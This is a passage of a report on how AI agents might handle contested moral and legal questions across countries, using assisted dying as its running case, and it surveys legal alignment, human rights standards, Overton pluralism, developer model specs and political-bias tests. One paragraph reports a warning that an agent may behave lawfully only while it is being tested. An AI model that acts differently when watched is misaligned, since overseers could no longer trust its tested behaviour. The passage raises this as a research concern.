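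In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. A driver had badly injured his passenger, whose pain and other non-economic losses came to $750,000. Nebraska law allowed the full amount, while Kansas law capped it at $250,000. The accident happened in one of these states, and both people lived in the other. Some versions placed the court in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident, and others in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where the two people lived. They also varied whether the driver or the passenger seemed more sympathetic.

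GPT-5 chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Some of the gap may reflect the judges' sense of justice. Only 31% of them applied the cap, though 46% would have if they had all followed the law, and the looser South Dakota standard may have given them room to avoid it. Posner and Saran are therefore somewhat concerned by the model's perfect score. Judges who bend a rule for moral reasons may help the law develop and keep public support, and a model that always follows the rules would not contribute in this way.

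The result suggests that recent models can apply a choice-of-law rule when someone gives them the rule. GPT-5 had the facts, both sides' arguments, the full text of the authorities and the name of the state its court was in. The agent in the London case has only a user's message. It would also reach different answers under the two kinds of rule. Under a rule like Wyoming's, it would apply the law in Zurich, if the death is the event that counts. Under one like South Dakota's, it would probably apply the law of England, where the man and his family live.

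Conflict-of-laws rules give the developer well-tested ways of connecting a dispute to a place, but they don't settle whose rules an agent should start from. Each court starts from the choice-of-law rules of its own jurisdiction, but an agent does not sit in any court, so somebody must choose for it. Kolt and colleagues ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that choice. Letting users choose would allow the man in London to select Swiss law, which would defeat the purpose of the English prohibition.

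The rules also apply mainly in civil cases. Criminal courts generally apply only their own country's criminal law, and ask whether it extends to what the defendant did. Several countries' criminal laws can extend to the same act, and no rule then selects one for the agent to follow, unlike in a car accident, where the Wyoming rule does.

### What the law permits and what is right

Even if the developer settles all this and the agent gets the local law right, which has to be tested separately, whether going to Zurich would be wrong is still an open question. Supporters of legal alignment accept this and reply that legal alignment is a lower bound. An agent can decline to book the trip, explain the English offence, and leave the moral question to some other method.

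The reply works less well for contested questions than for fraud or theft. A lower bound on ethical conduct should rule out only things that are wrong, but someone who believes that a dying man has a right to help in dying would say that English law rules out something good. Adding ethical standards to the law cannot fix that, because the agent has already refused. In Switzerland, where the law permits the help, the lower bound does not settle whether the agent should give it.

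### The letter and the spirit

Hernandez Delgado poses a dilemma for anyone who hopes to avoid arguments about values by having AI follow the law. An agent that follows only the letter of the law may find the closest alternative that the wording allows. It might book the man a week's holiday in Zurich and leave him to contact the association himself. An agent that follows the spirit of the law must work out the rule's purpose, which Hernandez Delgado argues requires moral or social reasoning and so brings back the problem of aligning the system with values.

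Kolt and colleagues answer that lawyers have accepted methods for this work. Professional rules forbid frivolous arguments, for example, and courts avoid absurd readings. They suggest training systems to use these methods, and possibly to treat the law as a standard for their conduct, not just a list of penalties to avoid. This works in many cases. A Swiss judge can decide whether a nephew who stands to inherit had a selfish motive without deciding whether assisted suicide is right. The dilemma is more serious when people disagree about a law's purpose, as they might about the Suicide Act.

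Caputo compares two theories of how judges handle such cases. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should look for principles that fit past decisions and show the community's law in its best moral light. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein put more weight on analogies between particular cases, partly because people can often agree on the outcome of a case but not the reason for it. Dworkin's theory has an AI counterpart in Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic in which written principles guide the model's training. Sunstein's has one in case-based reasoning, in which the model works from a collection of examples that people have already decided.

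Principles and cases can each go wrong when used alone. A principle such as "be fair" leaves the model to decide what fairness means. Sunstein's example of a misused broad principle is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare. A collection of cases does not determine which similarities between cases matter. Booking the flight to Zurich resembles driving a friend to the airport in some ways and handing him the drug in others. Caputo proposes combining principles and cases. Members of the public would choose principles, judge test cases that a model generates from them, and give their reasons.

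Within England, that might produce a usable account of what counts as assisting. It would do less to settle differences between countries, because Sunstein's approach relies on people agreeing about the case even if they cannot agree about the theory, and English and Swiss law differ on the case. The developer could build a separate collection for each country, but would still have to decide which one to use for the man in London.

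Hernandez Delgado also warns that an agent may learn to behave lawfully only while someone is testing it. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that nobody can yet guarantee an agent's compliance. The same difficulty affects every other standard a developer might choose, so it is more a reason to be cautious about agents in general than to prefer another standard to the law.

### Unjust laws

Some laws have supported genocide, slavery and racial discrimination, and Kolt and colleagues say a well-aligned system must clearly refuse to comply with such laws. They are less sure about laws that are not openly immoral but entrench inequality, such as a tax that falls mainly on a minority with little political power. An agent that chose for itself which laws to obey could undermine the equal application of the law. But civil disobedience has sometimes been justified, and O'Keefe and colleagues think some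 disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve, so something valuable would be lost if agents never resisted any law.

Assisted dying is one of the uncertain cases, and an exception for unjust laws does not help much with it. Someone who thinks a dying adult should be free to choose will consider the English prohibition unjust. Archbishop Moth, who called the English bill wrong in principle, would presumably say the same of the Dutch statute. If the developer decides which of them is right, the agent is again following the developer's values, which legal alignment was supposed to avoid.

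The argument from legitimacy also depends on how a country makes its laws. Kolt and colleagues base it on the public's ability, in democratic societies under the rule of law, to take part in lawmaking and hold lawmakers to account. Where a government bans criticism of itself and holds no free elections, the argument gives an agent little reason to enforce the ban. A developer who wants to follow local law therefore needs a test for which governments and laws qualify, and that test cannot come from the local law. Kolt and colleagues mention international human rights law as one candidate.

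## The view that AI should apply the same human rights everywhere

Human rights are an obvious test for which local laws an AI system should obey, because governments wrote them partly to limit their own powers. On this view, a system should apply the same rights in Amsterdam, London and Budapest, and follow local law only as far as those rights allow.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and added two treaties in 1966. One of them, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, includes the right to life and freedom of expression, and binds the states that ratify it.

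### The case for one standard

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, note that most researchers on ethical AI work in Western institutions while people all over the world use the systems, so the researchers' values reach people who had no chance to contest them. Prabhakaran and colleagues look for an "overlapping consensus", meaning principles that people from different moral traditions can accept for different reasons. For example, a believer may oppose torture because God forbids it, and an atheist because of the pain it causes. They think human rights are the most promising candidate, since scholars have found support for these rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. They argue only that rights cover some especially important moral claims, not all of ethics.

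The other main argument is that rights protect people from their own governments. A system that follows local law is no use to a dissident whose government has outlawed dissent.

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) propose a way to implement the idea. They use only negative rights, such as the right not to be tortured, which forbid interference. They leave out positive rights, which entitle people to something such as education, because they see no reason why every AI system should have to provide it. Under their definition, an act accords with human rights if a court or similar body, applying an agreed convention, would judge that it does. The AI system learns to predict these judgments and discards any plan that it predicts the body would find in violation.

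To make the prediction, the system has to work out which rights are relevant, whether the plan interferes with them, and whether the law justifies the interference. The last step is usually the hardest because most rights are qualified. For example, a court can weigh free speech against privacy or national security. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute, which means nothing can outweigh them.

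Bajgar and Horenovsky rely on a court because the texts alone are too vague. They quote the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who observed that drafters keep charters abstract to get agreement, which leaves disagreements about substance for later. A court has to settle them case by case. But a system built this way can give a universal answer only where the court has ruled.

It is also unclear how human rights apply to software. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that human rights doctrine mainly concerns the relationship between states and individuals, though there is some guidance for the companies that make the software.

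### When local law conflicts with human rights

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which are not a treaty, say in Principle 23 that companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, companies should "seek ways to honour the principles" of human rights. The official commentary adds that a company that cannot fully respect these rights in some country should respect them as far as circumstances allow and be able to show what it did.

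This view does not go as far as telling companies to break the law. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) lists several responses to conflicting laws: complying in an alternative way, challenging the law in court, delaying, "responsible non-compliance", and leaving the country. If a government ordered a chatbot company to suppress criticism of the president, the company might contest the order and, in the meantime, withhold critical answers only in that country and tell users why.

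The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) applies the Guiding Principles to language models. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, cites Principle 19, under which companies should address harms linked to them through their business relationships. It concludes that developers should help businesses that build on their models understand when government pressure has influenced the answers. It also wants developers to publish their policies on government demands that conflict with human rights, and to tell users which country's restriction affected a reply.

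### Four cases on assisted dying

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Article 2 protects the right to life, and Article 8 protects private life, which judges have interpreted to include a person's decision about how and when to die. Both sides of the debate over assisted dying can therefore appeal to a right, and both have brought cases. The European Court of Human Rights reviewed the main cases in *Dániel Karsai v. Hungary* (2024).

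In *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a woman with advanced motor neurone disease wanted her husband to be able to help her die without risking prosecution. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the English ban on assisting suicide, although it had no exceptions. The judges reasoned that many terminally ill people are vulnerable, and that it was mainly for each state to assess how much abuse might follow if it relaxed the law. They also noted that English prosecutors could be lenient.

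In *Haas v. Switzerland* (2011), a man with severe bipolar disorder complained that the Swiss authorities would not give him access to a lethal drug. The Court left open whether a state ever has a duty to help someone end their life with dignity, and found that Switzerland would have met any such duty. But it held that a state that makes assisted suicide accessible must have a procedure for checking that the person's decision is free.

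*Mortier v. Belgium* (2022) came from the opposite direction. A man complained that Belgium had failed to protect the life of his mother, who had suffered from depression for about forty years and died by euthanasia. The Court held that the right to life does not in itself forbid a state to permit euthanasia, provided that there are sufficient safeguards. It set three requirements:

- a legal framework for the steps before euthanasia that satisfies Article 2;
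- compliance with that framework in the particular case;
- a review afterwards that offers the guarantees Article 2 requires.

Belgium failed only on the review, because the review board was not independent enough and the criminal investigation took too long.

Dániel Karsai was a Hungarian human rights lawyer with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease. Hungary bans assisted suicide and could also prosecute anyone there who helped him travel abroad to die. Karsai could have accepted sedation near the end, but he objected that it would take away what autonomy he had left. The European Court of Human Rights called his refusal a legitimate personal choice, but said that preferring to refuse available care could not oblige Hungary to legalise assisted dying. It found, by six votes to one, that Hungary had not violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It also saw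 nothing unusual in a ban that covers deaths abroad, so the man in London who wants to travel to Zurich would probably get little help from the Convention.

In a commentary named after the case, *Dániel Karsai v. Hungary*, Martin (2024) considers *Mortier* and *Karsai* especially important in clarifying what the Convention does and does not require. The Convention allows a country to permit assisted dying with safeguards, as Belgium does, or to ban it, as Hungary does.

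The global standard is similar. In *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee interprets the Covenant's right to life to mean that states that let doctors help patients to die must have robust safeguards to verify that the patient's decision is free, informed, explicit and unambiguous. The Committee does not tell other states to allow such help. An earlier draft, which the CRPD Committee (the UN committee on the rights of persons with disabilities) quoted in its comments, had two alternatives in brackets, that states "may allow" such help or "should not prevent" it. The second would have come close to requiring legalisation, but the final text contains neither.

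### The margin of appreciation

The European Court allows states a margin of appreciation, or latitude, where they disagree. The margin is usually narrow when an especially important part of someone's existence or identity is at stake, and it is wider when the member states have reached no consensus, particularly on sensitive moral questions.

In *Karsai* these two considerations conflicted. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the wish for an assisted death concerned the core of Karsai's private life. But most member states still prohibited assisted suicide, and the judges thought national authorities were better placed to assess how legalisation would affect their own societies. They therefore gave Hungary a "considerable" margin. They then had to decide whether Hungary had stayed within that margin. They said expressly that they were not deciding whether a different policy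 might have been acceptable.

*Right to Self-determined Death, European Court, and European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) raises the criticism that the Court abdicates its responsibility to protect rights uniformly across Europe when it relies on the margin in this way. If a right is universal, it seems odd that its content should differ between Austria and neighbouring countries.

Two of the judges in *Karsai* would have applied one answer to every country, but their answers were opposite. Gilberto Felici, the only one to find a violation, argued that the content of Convention rights does not depend on national laws, and that private life includes a right to resist one's own suffering, even by ending one's life. Krzysztof Wojtyczek argued that the Convention rules out legalising euthanasia or assisted suicide, because Article 2 lists every exception to the ban on intentional killing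 and neither is among them. A developer who wanted a firmer standard than the margin of appreciation would have to choose between these two interpretations of the Convention.

The standard can also change without anyone amending the Convention. Felici counted five member states that allowed both euthanasia and assisted suicide and seven more that allowed some form of assisted suicide. France has since passed a law, while the House of Commons and the Scottish Parliament both rejected bills in 2026. If enough countries legalise these practices, the margin may narrow, and a ban like Hungary's could become a violation. The majority allowed for this by saying that states should keep their laws under review. Wojtyczek objected that a human rights treaty ought to be "trend-proof", since its drafters were reacting to the political trends of the 1930s and 1940s.

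### What a system would learn from the judgments

If trained on these cases, the kind of system that Bajgar and Horenovsky propose would learn to classify the Hungarian ban as compliant, and also the Belgian law, as long as the reviews are independent and prompt. It would reject a law that let doctors end patients' lives without checking what the patients wanted. These classifications would be useful for assessing legislation, but someone in London who asked whether it would be wrong to help their father die would learn only that a state may allow or prohibit it.

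A model trained on cases labelled only "violation" or "no violation" might treat "no violation" as moral approval. It would then learn from *Pretty* that banning assisted suicide is right, and from most of the findings in *Mortier* that permitting euthanasia is right.

*Lings v. Denmark* (2022) is also relevant to the request for help. A retired doctor convicted in Denmark of assisting suicides argued that his conviction violated his freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It found no support in its case law for a right to assisted suicide, including a right to information or assistance that goes beyond general information about suicide. A family could not easily argue, then, that a chatbot violates their Convention rights by refusing to name a lethal dose. But the judgment shows only that Denmark was free to punish the doctor, and it does not require Switzerland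 to punish the same conduct.

Another difficulty is that the margin of appreciation belongs to states. The judges defer to Hungary because its authorities know Hungarian conditions, and that reason does not apply to a software company in California. If the company treats the margin as belonging to the user's state, it is again following local law, with the required safeguards added. If it answers the moral question itself, it needs some basis other than these judgments.

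### Where human rights law does give an answer

Human rights law requires more of states on abortion than on assisted dying. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states must provide safe, legal and effective access to abortion when the woman's life and health are at risk, or when continuing the pregnancy would cause her substantial pain or suffering, most notably after rape or incest or when the pregnancy is not viable. In other cases states may regulate abortion, but not in ways that drive women to unsafe procedures.

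A system that followed the Committee would therefore have to reject a total ban, whatever the local legislature had decided. An opponent of abortion could reply that the Covenant does not mention abortion, and that governments ratified the Covenant, not the Committee's interpretation.

The answer is clearest on criticism of rulers. The Oversight Board relies on the Human Rights Committee's view that laws penalising criticism of a government are incompatible with the Covenant. If someone asks for a leaflet criticising a king whose country forbids such criticism, this standard favours writing it. However, the Board found that models refuse such requests more often when the government is repressive. The standard still has limits, and the Board has told Meta to remove posts that incite violence. The system could also warn the user about the local law, since the leaflet could lead to a prison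 sentence even if international law protects it.

Conflict of interest explains why speech gets a firm answer and assisted dying does not better than agreement among governments does. A government that bans criticism of itself has a stake in the outcome, whereas a parliament that bans assisted dying is weighing some citizens' wishes against the risk to others. In a free country, those citizens can campaign to change the law. The universal standard protects their ability to campaign and leaves the decision on assisted dying to the vote. Agreement among governments cannot fully explain the difference, because many governments punish their critics. If latitude depended only on how many states had a ban, repressive governments could gain it by adopting the same bans. Abortion fits the conflict-of-interest explanation less well, since legislators there are also weighing interests, and the Committee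 still takes part of the decision away from them.

### Whether the standard is Western

The most common objection to universal rights is that they reflect Western priorities. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether language models that are less Western in outlook also respect human rights less. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They gave five models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries. GPT-3.5's answers were the closest to those of WEIRD countries, and the answers of BLOOM, a model trained on text in 46 languages, were the furthest from them. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional charters.

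The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that violated at least one article, with the models ordered roughly from most to least WEIRD.

| Model | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration (South East Asia) | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
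| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely than GPT-4 to violate human rights under the Universal Declaration. But Qwen was only 0.1 points worse than GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, and BLOOM did better than GPT-3.5 on all three regional charters. The study covered five models, all now old, so GPT-4's lead could easily come from better training in general.

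The judging was also imperfect. It matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but one listed violation was a model's answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running for election. That answer describes what happens in elections, and someone could give it to defend political rights.

Answers to individual survey questions are better evidence of a conflict. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, 91% of respondents in New Zealand chose "never", but only 23% in Tajikistan did. A model cannot both reproduce the Tajik answers and treat women's equality as a universal right.

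Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that Western states have sometimes used human rights for their own political ends. But they point out that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration included representatives from China, Chile, Lebanon and India, and that anti-colonial movements later invoked human rights against Western powers. More than 170 states, most of them non-Western, have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

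Ratification is good evidence that a government accepted the Covenant's wording, but weaker evidence that it accepted what the wording implies. Thailand is a party to the Covenant and still punishes insults to its king. Wide ratification therefore gives a developer strong grounds for treating free expression as a shared principle, but weaker grounds for adopting everything the Human Rights Committee says about abortion. It supports neither side on assisted dying, which the Covenant does not mention.

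## The view that AI should set out the range of positions and take no side

The European Court of Human Rights leaves the law on assisted dying to each state, and an AI developer could similarly leave the moral question to each user. The system would explain the positions people hold and their reasons, without giving a verdict.

### The case for restraint

A priest or family doctor who calls assisted dying wrong influences perhaps a few hundred people, and the next priest or doctor may disagree. A popular chatbot gives much the same answer to everyone who asks. If ten million people asked it and its answer changed one mind in a hundred, 100,000 people would shift toward the same view.

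There is some evidence that an AI system's slant can influence users' views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also leaned towards it. But few people feel as strongly about social media as they do about euthanasia, and the experiment did not test how long the effect lasts.

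A developer would have to know the truth about assisted dying before it could justify moving people towards it, though someone who is sure that assisted dying is wrong might see no harm in doing so. A model's own opinion is poor evidence of the truth when it may depend on how an engineer pooled the raters' comparisons. People who know all the relevant facts still disagree about assisted dying, because they weigh autonomy and the protection of vulnerable people differently. OpenAI also doubts its own authority, arguing in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that without such restraint it would be adjudicating morality very broadly.

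### Overton pluralism

In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues used the term "Overton pluralism" for an approach in which an AI system answers a contested question by presenting the whole range of reasonable positions. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time. Overton pluralism is one form of pluralistic alignment, which aims to get AI systems to represent human disagreement instead of averaging it away.

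A system that tries to set out the range of reasonable positions can fail by leaving one out or by including an unreasonable one. It can also give five versions of the same argument and appear to have covered five positions. Wu and Bodhwani add that a varied answer proves little by itself, since it may include views that nobody in the relevant population holds. To show that a system is Overton-pluralistic, researchers need a list of positions that people have put forward or recognised as defensible.

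Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to set out a range of perspectives without being asked. They started from ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations with perspectives written by an OpenAI model and reviewed by people. Many of the perspectives repeated one another, so Fu and colleagues removed duplicates and made sure that each situation had at least five distinct ones, which became its reference list.

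The model first learned the format from 16,000 examples, each with a list of perspectives followed by a summary in ordinary prose. In the next stage, it wrote several answers to the same question and software gave each answer a reward:

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + up to 0.2 for format

Coverage is the share of the reference list that the answer includes, and uniqueness is the share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct from one another. A second, smaller model measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. The software pairs a perspective in the answer with one on the list only if each is the other's closest match, so one vague sentence cannot count as several positions. Training then makes answers that scored above their group's average more likely.

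Suppose the question is whether to help a terminally ill friend travel abroad to die, and the reference list contains autonomy, relief of suffering, the sanctity of life, protection of vulnerable people, and respect for the law. An answer with four distinct perspectives, three of them on the list, has a coverage of 0.6 and earns about 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. This is approximate because the real scheme converts the first two shares into rewards in steps. The fourth perspective earns nothing for coverage, even if a Dutch doctor would find it obvious, and replacing it with one on the list would add about 0.3.

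Without the small reward for uniqueness, the answers kept getting longer as the model padded them to increase coverage. When Fu and colleagues made this reward as large as the coverage reward, the model covered fewer of the listed perspectives.

The table gives the main results for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. The first score is the average probability, estimated by another model, that an answer expresses the reference perspectives. The second score, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from OP-Bench, a separate test of how well answers cover people's views on social and political questions.

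| Model | New ValuePrism situations (%) | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, not asked for several perspectives | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after the training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The training works, but the small model beat GPT-5.4 only on situations from the dataset it had trained on, where it could learn what kind of perspective the list tends to contain. On OP-Bench, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, and both models scored less than half of the maximum.

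Fu and colleagues acknowledge that ValuePrism may favour the values of majority groups. The dataset is also somewhat circular as a standard, because a language model wrote the perspectives that other models now learn to reproduce. Human reviewers find it harder to notice missing perspectives than to remove bad ones.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company's models should behave. For example, a model asked "Should euthanasia be legal?" should generally present the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". The *Model Spec* makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations. If someone asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly answer that these are wrong.

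A separate rule bars the model from pursuing an agenda of its own. OpenAI's list of ways to steer the user includes selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics. A model that declined to discuss euthanasia at all would therefore break the rule, even though it expressed no opinion.

OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the latest version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds it similar to the old text in philosophy and practice. However, its description of the highest-level rules, which users and operators cannot override, now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". That phrase alone does not settle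 which country's law applies to a user in London who writes to a clinic in Zurich.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. Anthropic compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people across moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most heated ones. If someone asks directly, it may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between the two companies, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue.

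The two companies also differ on when a model should withhold its opinion. OpenAI's 2025 wording applies to moral questions in general, with an exception for fundamental rights. Anthropic's applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and it gives the ethics of abortion as its example. Both lead to the same answer on assisted dying, but they could lead to different answers if someone asked whether a state may ban abortion even when the woman's life is in danger. The UN Human Rights Committee considers such a ban a violation, so OpenAI's exception might apply, and the model would then call the ban wrong. Under Anthropic's wording, the model might still withhold its opinion, since some informed people defend the ban because of their values.

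Neither company claims that its own staff should decide all this alone. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. A sample of that size can include only a few people from most countries, so it is little evidence that Hungarians or Belgians would accept the rule on euthanasia.

### How the companies measure even-handedness

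OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins with the statement that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". To measure bias, OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model then graded the answers for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's political emotion, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias, but most ChatGPT conversations are not about politics, so that figure would be low even for a fairly biased model.

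A press critique, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and mainly measures how the model behaves. A model could avoid all five faults and still get the facts about one side's position wrong.

In November 2025, Anthropic published its own test, which used 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides, such as an essay for each party's health policy. A grading model then compared the depth and quality of the two answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides alike in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models tested and scored 94%.

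The same test recorded how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1's answers did so 46% of the time and Sonnet 4.5's 28%, although the two models' even-handedness scores were almost the same. A model can treat two sides equally by writing a one-sided essay for each, which is reasonable if users ask for essays but is not Overton pluralism.

Both companies started from American politics. Their tests would detect a model that wrote better essays for Democrats than for Republicans, but they reveal little about how a model describes a Dutch debate over euthanasia for people with dementia.

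The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a test that would work better across jurisdictions. Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view, then choose the answer whose lowest approval rate from any side is highest. Suppose 85% of supporters of assisted dying and 40% of opponents consider one answer fair, while 65% and 62% consider a second answer fair. Researchers would choose the second because its lowest approval rate is 62%, compared with 40% for the first. The people who hold a view, rather than the developer, decide whether an answer describes it fairly. But the developer still has to decide which sides exist and where to recruit people from each, and people may approve of a description that flatters their side.

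### What governments mean by neutrality

Some governments have begun to regulate the political content of AI answers, and they do not agree on what a neutral answer is.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on putting these terms into contracts. The order covers only what agencies buy, so a company can still sell a different model to the public.

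In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a broader policy statement on companies that steer their AI systems towards undisclosed ideological objectives. This could count as deception if those objectives displace what consumers ask for or reasonably expect, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). A company that secretly tuned its chatbot to discourage assisted dying might be breaking the law. If it told users, it might not be, because the draft emphasises disclosure and does not prohibit such steering outright, as the law firm BCLP explains in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). BCLP adds that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give.

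The comment period on the FTC's proposal closed on 31 July. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026) describes opponents' argument that the proposal unconstitutionally regulates speech. The opponents come from different political camps. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, warns against a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026). Free Press, a progressive media group, accuses the agency of making itself the judge of which "ideological" statements are true in *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort*.

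This objection is strongest for moral questions. The FTC could check whether a chatbot described the French law correctly, but there is no accurate answer to "Would it be wrong?" that the agency could compare with the chatbot's verdict. Even within the United States, governments disagree about what counts as distortion. Colorado passed its AI law to protect people from discrimination by algorithms, but to the FTC, the law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideology.

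China's rules do not require AI to be neutral on political questions. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Under a technical standard that took effect in November 2025, developers test their model with two banks of questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank, which contains questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those in the second, which checks for excessive caution.

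Setting out the arguments for and against one-party rule would be an example of Overton pluralism, but a model that did so in China could break the Interim Measures. If its developer removed the arguments against one-party rule to meet the Chinese standard, the model would be hard to sell to a US agency as ideologically neutral. Assisted dying is less politically sensitive, and none of these rules mentions it.

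### Whose range of positions

Countries also differ in which positions their citizens consider reasonable. In the Netherlands, people argue about whether a doctor should act on a written request for euthanasia from a patient who now has dementia. In England, a bill to allow assisted dying only for people with less than six months to live has just failed, and many of its supporters would call the Dutch practice extreme. An answer that covers the English debate may therefore leave out the question that most divides the Dutch.

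Fu and colleagues define the Overton window as W(t), the set of acceptable views at time t. This definition does not include country, and their reference lists do not vary with the user's country. No one else seems to have tested the idea by country either. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research published up to October 2026 and found four eligible studies of Overton pluralism, none of which compared a model's answers with the range of views in a particular country or region.

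One solution is to include every position that is law or has substantial support somewhere, and to name the place. The family in London would then learn that Dutch law does not require a short life expectancy, that French law will require an advanced or terminal illness, and that their own law forbids assistance. This suits assisted dying because there are few legal models. It works less well for wife-beating, which most survey respondents in Tajikistan did not rule out. OpenAI's exception for fundamental rights would suggest leaving out their view. That may be right, but the developer would then be limiting the range by its own moral judgement rather than staying neutral.

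The other solution is to use the range of views in the user's country. This produces a shorter and more relevant answer, but it rewards censorship. If a government jails its critics, surveys and newspapers there will show little disagreement, and a system that copies the local range will leave the critics out too.

The exception for human rights does not settle the question of assisted dying either. In *Karsai*, Judges Felici and Wojtyczek drew opposite conclusions from the same Convention. On either judge's reading, one side of the debate is defending a rights violation, so the model should not present the question as open.

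### How a balanced answer can lean

A system can include every position and still favour one. An answer on assisted dying might open with three sentences on a dying patient's wish for dignity and then mention that "some religious groups have concerns". A coverage score could count both positions, but a reader would not learn that the surgeon Zubir Ahmed opposed the English bill because doctors so often misjudge how long a patient has left. The order of the arguments and the number of qualifications attached to each can also favour one position, and models may hedge more in one language than in another.

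OpenAI's 2025 text addresses part of this problem with guidance that the model should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. For assisted dying, however, acceptance depends on who is asked. In the survey by Mroz and colleagues, Belgian doctors were about twice as likely as Italian ones to favour euthanasia for themselves. An answer proportioned to Belgian opinion would seem slanted in Italy, and an answer that split the space equally would overstate the opposition among Belgian doctors.

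Defenders of restraint can reply that these faults are a matter of degree. A slightly slanted survey of views still gives readers the arguments they need to disagree with it, while a verdict gives them much less. Developers could also use the Center for Human-Compatible AI's approval measure to detect and reduce slant, as long as they test separately in Belgium and Italy.

### When someone has to decide

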